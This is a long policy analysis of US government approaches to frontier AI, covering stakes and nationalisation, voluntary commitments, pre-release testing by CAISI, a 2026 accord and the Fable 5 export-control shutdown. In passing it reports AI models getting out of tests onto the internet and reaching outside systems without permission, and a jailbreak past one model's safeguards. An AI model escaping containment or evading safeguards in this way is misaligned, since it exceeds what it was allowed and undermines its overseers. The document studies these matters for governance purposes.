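Those who argue for government ownership on safety grounds are mostly commentators. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argued that a few rich men should not control it. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman suspects such forecasts may be sales talk, but he sees that as another reason not to trust the companies' owners.

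| Proposal | Government's share | Power over decisions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Not specified | Not specified | Profits for the public |
| Altman, as reported | 5% | None reported | Profits for the public |
| Sanders | 50% | Voting shares and board seats | Profits and public control, including the power to slow AI down |
| Ackerman | Nationalisation | Full control | Safety, jobs and freedom |

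### What the Intel stake shows

Trump's template for taking stakes in AI companies is the government's deal with Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the government acquired about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company in grants. The stake was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and later fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The government took no seat on Intel's board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in OpenAI on the same terms would give officials no power to stop a dangerous model.

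The "golden share" in U.S. Steel that the government received in 2025 is a better precedent for safety. It lets the government veto some of the company's decisions. The government could ask an AI company for a veto over releasing a new model without taking any of its profits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points out that Sanders combines the two aims, safety and a share of the profits, and praises both. A government can pursue either one alone.

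Even the 50% stake Sanders proposed might not determine who decides whether to release a model. Shareholders rarely vote on product releases, so the government's influence would depend mainly on its board members. A tied board vote would block a release if the board had to approve it, but not if managers could go ahead unless the board objected.

### Arguments over ownership

Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if AI executives are right in warning that AI will destroy many people's livelihoods, they can hardly call it unfair for the public to own part of their companies. That answers a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that a government would run the companies more safely.

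A government that owned shares would also lose money if it slowed the companies down. If a delay cut the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, the loss would be $700 billion and the yearly dividend would fall by about $100 a person. Voters who relied on the dividend might object. Trump already links the industry's earnings to his reluctance to restrain it. In the September interview, he said that he didn't have to destroy the industry, and then said, "We're making a lot of money with that industry."

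Private shareholders have the same financial motive, but a government has to answer to the people an accident would harm. This accountability is the best argument for public ownership as a safety measure. Hanford is a reason to doubt that it would be enough, especially if officials could keep accidents secret.

Ownership could also make the government a less impartial regulator and customer. In CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market research organisation, compared the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. According to the Cato Institute, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asked who would win a contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. AI adds a further conflict, because the Commerce Department holds the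 Intel shares and also runs CAISI, which tests AI models.

Adam Thierer opposes both full nationalisation and smaller government stakes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials with shares would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is strongest against Sanders's plan, which gives officials real power over companies. It is weaker against a passive 5% stake in every large developer, although smaller developers would still have to compete with rivals partly owned by the government.

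### What the law allows

The simplest legal way for the government to acquire a stake is for the company to agree to sell or give it shares. But Mint reports that analysts consider the authority for many of the recent deals untested. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that doesn't include AI companies.

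Taking over an unwilling company would be much harder. The Defense Production Act lets the president make businesses accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. It also lets the president demand information, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI used this power to make developers report their safety tests. The original 1950 act also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

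Emergency powers would probably not be enough for a president to take over an AI company. Declaring a national emergency lets a president use only the powers that Congress has provided for emergencies. The most important of these, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, applies to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A 1948 conscription law comes closer, because it lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory order for military supplies. Nobody has established whether that law would cover an AI company.

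In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on any statute. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him in June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him that power. The steelworkers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

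Courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when he acts against its will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category, because Congress had passed other procedures for such cases and had declined to add a seizure power when it rewrote labour law in 1947. A president who seized an AI company could face the same difficulty, because Congress let the requisition power lapse.

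Congress could nationalise the AI companies, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn of 2026, about a fifth of federal spending in 2025.

Sanders avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax. The companies would probably argue that taking half their stock is a seizure of property rather than a tax. They could also call it a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. It is hard to predict how the courts would rule, because the United States has never had a tax like it.

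### Staff and computing power

Even a lawful takeover of an AI company might give the government less than it paid for. The Manhattan Project's largest uranium plant, by contrast, was a building about half a mile long at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Whoever held the building and its equipment controlled its output, and a worker who resigned could not build another.

An AI company depends far more on its staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The government can't force researchers to stay, and many own shares that a takeover would affect. It could pay a private contractor to run the company, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its facilities, so that staff at least wouldn't be limited to civil-service salaries. The government would also own the existing models,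 but without the researchers these would fall behind competitors' models within months.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government that took them over would acquire those rental contracts rather than the data centres. The chips in those data centres also need replacing every few years, and most are made in Taiwan.

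A government monopoly like the one Congress created in 1946 would be even harder to establish for AI. No American company was producing fissile material for itself in 1946, so Congress could bar private companies from the field with one act. A similar law for AI would have to cover several large developers and their suppliers, and it would not apply to the Chinese companies whose models are only months behind.

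Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a uranium plant. They are large and fixed in place, and the biggest use so much electricity that officials can easily find them. A government that controlled them could limit the training of new models without employing any researchers, although it could not recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

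## Testing agreements and voluntary commitments with AI developers

Since 2023, the US government has dealt with frontier models mainly through voluntary commitments from developers and agreements that let officials test models before release, rather than through ownership or binding law.

### Why a company promises what no law requires

A company may restrain itself to prevent a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Companies first decide how many precautions to take. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law, which requires people to inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they campaign, lawmakers set a binding standard. Companies can predict the public's decision, so they take just enough precautions to make a campaign not worthwhile.

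In an invented example, an industry could take ten precautions, each worth $10 million to the public and costing the companies $6 million. A law would require all ten, and campaigning for it would cost the public $30 million. If the companies did nothing, the law would be worth $100 million to the public, far more than the campaign would cost. If they took seven precautions voluntarily, the law would add three more, worth $30 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning, and the industry would spend $42 million instead of $60 million.

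| Cost of campaigning for a law | Precautions companies take | Cost to companies | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 9 | $54 million | $90 million |
| $30 million | 7 | $42 million | $70 million |
| $80 million | 2 | $12 million | $20 million |
| $100 million or more | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The public does no worse in this example than it would by campaigning, because seven precautions without a campaign are worth $70 million, the same as ten precautions minus the campaign's $30 million cost. But when laws are hard to pass, as in the lower rows, companies can satisfy the public with very few precautions.

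The economists tested their model on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Releases fell more where membership had grown. This supports the model, although people who join conservation groups may also pressure companies directly, as customers or neighbours.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. In the model, the public can see what precautions companies have taken, but outsiders can seldom see how an AI company tests or guards its systems. The model also assumes that precautions stay in place once companies have taken them, as when a factory installs a filter and usually keeps it, but an AI company can cut back its testing within weeks.

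Companies may also make promises for reasons other than preventing a law. Some promises require only what the company already planned to do, and others may please customers or officials who award contracts.

### The promises and the order of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised to:

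- test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using outside testers as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to identify AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can do, where they fail and how they should be used
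- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it left out GPT-4 and the other models then available. A company that trailed the leaders might never have had to keep its promises. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

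The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made part of one commitment compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, about five times what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. These companies had to tell the government how they were training the model, how they protected its weights and how it had performed in safety tests, but officials could not use the order to block a release.

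The companies' voluntary commitments did not stop the government from pursuing compulsory rules, which an executive order called for about three months later. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies' promises remained in force on paper.

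### Whether the companies kept their promises

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company ran a programme to detect insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only information that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

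The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed most recently, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged about 74%, and the other ten companies averaged around 40%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Every company published what its models could do, which also advertises them.

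The best result, 92% for identifying AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because the researchers gave full points to the half of the companies that made no models producing either. The other eight companies averaged 84%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of them was to report publicly, so a company could have kept the others without publishing anything. Secrecy is especially reasonable for security measures, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mainly used other developers' models.

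High scores can mislead too. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services hides some abuse from investigators. Anthropic was one of three companies with the highest score for protecting model weights, yet in November 2026 it delayed training its next model partly to improve that protection. The rubric also gives seven points for public reporting and only two for rewarding outsiders who find flaws, so a company that writes thorough reports scores well.

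The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed than of what they did. It also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and made nobody responsible for checking them. They recommend specifying what evidence would show that a promise had been kept, and publishing a progress report after, for example, six months.

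### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Government testing can supply some of the missing evidence. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply these models with some or all safeguards removed. A finished product may refuse to help with a cyberattack, but that refusal doesn't show whether the model could carry one out. Without the safeguards, testers can measure the underlying ability, which matters if a user gets around the refusals or someone steals the model's weights.

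In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI continued to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

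No law specifically establishes CAISI, so a president could close it or change its purpose again. It also has trouble hiring people the White House trusts. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic shares to become its director and lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. If the government excludes everyone with such links, it will struggle to find testers who understand frontier models.

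### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". After Mythos, he warned technology executives, including Altman and Amodei, that such models could let attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. In *Can cybersecurity policy keep up with AI*, law scholar Kevin Frazier, interviewed by Tews, traces the June 2026 executive order to this "Mythos moment".

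Mythos probably had more effect than earlier warnings because the danger was specific and already existed. Organisations with access could see what the model found in their own software, so officials did not have to accept a forecast about future AI or trust Anthropic's motives.

The administration's first known response was informal. On 30 April it blocked Anthropic from expanding Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Reports emerged on 4 May that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs. Meta was not among the five. The timing fits the idea that companies make promises when regulation looks likely, but the five must have begun negotiating before the reports came out.

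Even a voluntary review was controversial. The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement in practice and slow American companies down. Trump said he did not want to interfere with the country's lead over China.

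The president's supporters disagreed among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that if the order were cancelled, officials would still seek access to AI models through private deals with no settled rules. The intervention in Project Glasswing supports their argument, because it came before there was any published process for deciding who could use such a model.

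### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a revised order less than two weeks later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

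A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

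The 30 days come before a developer gives a model to organisations such as banks and power companies. News reports often wrongly described them as a review before public release, as Just Security, a law and policy website, points out. If a company planned to give those organisations a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, but the order sets no date for public release. Just Security is concerned that the NSA could designate a model by a secret procedure, after which the government and the developer could restrict it to a small group indefinitely.

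The shorter window reduces the burden of taking part for developers and the workload for testers. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. If all six had been covered and the developers had allowed the full time, officials would have been reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. However, a month may be too short to find every danger, especially if testers need to build new tests.

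The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. It contains no penalty for a developer that does not take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that such a developer might find it harder to win government contracts or join the trusted partners. The order also does not limit the government's other powers, and officials used one of them in 2026 to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline.

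Before the agencies had finished the framework, OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill has reasons to accept a request even if it would oppose a rule requiring the same thing. The episode shows that officials can influence a release without a licensing law, although one case isn't enough to tell whether a company would agree to a much more expensive delay.

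The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass tests they had seen. These reasons apply less to the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result. Unless those rules are published, outsiders can't judge whether the framework has changed any decision.

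### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments and had a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of checks:

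- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

In response to recent events, the companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". Anthropic had already disclosed four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test and reached outside systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

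The accord created no legal requirements, though Trump, who had rejected calls for a slowdown, described it as morally binding. Unlike the 2023 commitments, it assigns checking to particular people, including some outside the company. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method.

AI auditors have no common rules to check against and no public overseer, so a company could choose one that asks easy questions. The US steamboat law of 1838 left a similar gap, because owners paid their own inspectors and no standard defined a sound boiler. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, but those auditors check the accounts against common rules, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the firms that audit listed American companies.

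On 4 October Trump announced a task force to decide what the government's role in AI should be. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, and its members include Vance, Bessent and Sacks. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

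Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, as Reuters reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

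These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. The order of the steps is less reassuring, because companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply, and each company could set its own standards.

The theory of self-regulation explains part of the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology, and a more confident public is less likely to demand a law. However, the accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Amodei's later request for binding law also fits the theory poorly, so the six companies may well have signed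 for different reasons.

### Testing in the United Kingdom

Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI at Bletchley Park. Leading companies said at the summit that governments should be able to test their models before release. But in April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had still not given the institute early access.

Access later improved. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them, and published their findings. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to emphasise crime and national security.

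The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so, like CAISI, it depends on the companies' consent. Levi and colleagues nevertheless consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the American government's. Britain's readiness to hire from the industry has probably helped. The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research, whereas similar experience counted against Burns at CAISI.

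The institute also publishes much of what it finds, so other researchers can question its methods and customers can compare models. But a company might hesitate to share a model if bad results could become public. American officials can promise more secrecy, and they have more influence over the leading developers, most of which are American and want government contracts.

### When a company breaks a promise

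The first difficulty with voluntary commitments is agreeing that a company has broken one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to assess their most powerful models for severe risks and to be open about how outsiders, including governments, took part. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. TIME reported that Britain's AI Security Institute received the model only after its release.

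That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was keeping them, and it had described the first version as experimental. The Seoul text contained no deadline for publishing and no rule on whether an experimental release counted. Google received some bad publicity but no official penalty.

American law offers a slower remedy. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about something that matters to them, and a broken public promise can qualify. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking promises about users' privacy, and Facebook accepted a binding order but paid no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC found that it had violated the order.

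A similar case against an AI company would need a clear promise. The FTC could more easily prove that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than that it had failed to "empower" a safety team. Shareholders of a listed company such as Anthropic could also sue if false safety claims had misled them. These remedies punish deception, so a company that openly abandoned a promise would be much harder to pursue.

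The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines with the companies. He therefore knows what they promised, but he may be reluctant to accuse them of breaking an agreement that the president has presented as a success.

The remaining sanction, described in the economists' model, is that campaigning for a law becomes worthwhile again if a company drops its precautions. This works only if people find out that the company has dropped them. The accord sends the auditors' reports to a committee of each company's own board, so the public may learn that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

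## Secrecy orders and export controls, from cryptography to AI models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to Anthropic's two newest models. From the 1970s to the 1990s, American officials had used export law and secrecy orders to control cryptography. They warned that researchers' work was too dangerous to publish, while researchers warned that government-approved encryption was too weak.

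### How the two instruments work

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a secrecy order, which forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors risk two years in prison if they break the order and can claim compensation if they obey it. An invention becomes secret under the act only when an official issues an order, unlike "Restricted Data" about nuclear weapons, which is secret without one.

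An export control lets the owner keep using a technology but requires a licence to send it abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in California shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

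### The warning about short keys

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) proposed an IBM design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for unclassified government and commercial data. DES scrambled each message with a secret 56-bit key, so there were 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. Anyone who could try them all could read the message.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University, who had no part in designing DES, warned the National Bureau of Standards that its 56-bit key was too short. Their 1977 paper, *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard*, described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about a day. The paper estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, or roughly $10,000 a day over five years of use. Since it would find the right key after half a day on average,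 each message would cost about $5,000 to break. Every extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have raised that cost to about $1.3 million.

The bureau replied that DES was secure enough for its purpose. Participants at a 1976 bureau workshop thought a machine able to find a key in a day would cost about $70 million and probably would not exist by 1990. The bureau adopted the standard in January 1977, and the government reaffirmed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993.

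| Source of the figure | Cost of the machine | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau's workshop, 1976 (forecast for 1990) | About $70 million | One day |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1977 (design) | $20 million | Half a day |
| Michael Wiener, a Canadian cryptographer, 1993 (design) | $1 million | 3.5 hours |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation, 1998 (working machine) | Under $250,000 | About 4.5 days |

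The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built its machine to settle the argument. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours and won a public contest. NIST replaced DES in 2001 with a standard whose keys have at least 128 bits.

Diffie and Hellman were right that 56 bits would not be enough for long. Nobody publicly built a machine to crack such keys for another 21 years, which gives the bureau's reply some support, although an intelligence agency with one would have kept it secret. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to accept a 48-bit key, and 56 bits was a compromise. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design but had convinced IBM that a shorter key was adequate. The public had to weigh a warning from independent researchers against reassurance from a government whose spies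 benefited from weaker encryption.

### Secrecy orders and the review of papers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, that presenting cryptography papers at its upcoming international conference could break arms export rules, which then classed encryption as a munition. The NSA said that Meyer had written on his own initiative. Hellman presented his students' papers for them on the advice of a university lawyer, because a long court case would have damaged their careers more than his.

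The Patent Office issued two secrecy orders on encryption devices in April 1978, at the NSA's request. One covered a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had designed for telephones and radios. The government lifted Davida's order in June, after his university protested publicly, and Nicolai's in October.

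The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still wanted to see research before publication. In 1981 a study group formed by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency. The NSA could ask an author to change or withhold a paper, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

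The system caused few public disputes, but it could not stop other people from releasing a withheld paper. In 1989 Xerox withheld its researcher Ralph Merkle's paper on new ciphers after the NSA objected. A copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s businesses wanted strong encryption, and the police feared it would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher and an 80-bit key. That length allows about 17 million times as many keys as DES.

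Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of this key into two parts and gave each to a different agency. During a call, the chip also transmitted a block of data containing the call's encrypted temporary key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts, recover the temporary key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a chip checked this block with only a 16-bit code. A user could therefore try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not decode. Few people outside government bought the phones anyway, because buying them was voluntary and foreign customers had little reason to want a phone whose keys American agencies held.

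### How the export rules gave way

Export rules had more effect than Clipper on the encryption people used. In the early 1990s American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys had no more than 40 bits. DES has 65,536 times as many possible keys as a 40-bit cipher. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and one with weak encryption elsewhere.

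The export rules also restricted what programmers could publish. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. The rules did not cover books, so anyone abroad could buy this one and type or scan in the code.

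Daniel Bernstein, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, sued in 1995 because officials had told him he needed a licence to publish a cipher he had written. In 1999 an appeals court ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. The law professor Peter Junger brought another case, in which a different appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

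Pressure from software companies probably mattered at least as much as these cases. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and at least 167 of the products used strong ciphers. American companies could therefore argue that the controls lost them customers without keeping encryption from anyone. In January 2000 the government let them export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let anyone post encryption source code online after notifying officials.

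The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday software by several years. This presumably helped American intelligence agencies, but they have never published enough for outsiders to judge how much. Some of the harm appeared much later, in 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys designed for export and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them. Breaking one of these keys took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing power.

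Secrecy did not stop other people from making the same discoveries. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. They told nobody outside government, but Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976. By 1974, IBM's designers had found differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli researchers published it about 16 years later.

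In his study for RAND, Vermeer concludes that knowledge and software are far harder to govern than physical assets, and advises caution about copying the encryption rules for AI. However, a developer can turn off a frontier model within hours if it runs only on computers the developer controls or rents, whereas nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it.

### Fable 5, from launch to shutdown

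Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing. The public could use Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help with hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

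Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials had called at 1pm, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10pm users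 had lost access to Fable 5.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

On Saturday the former AI adviser David Sacks published the administration's version of events. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, and talks continued for the next two weeks. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took part, while Amodei stayed in the background, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

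### Whether the weakness justified the order

Officials described the order as a last resort. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that the government had asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the weakness gave the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected users of Mythos 5. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Several people told the broadcaster that officials had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the June executive order.

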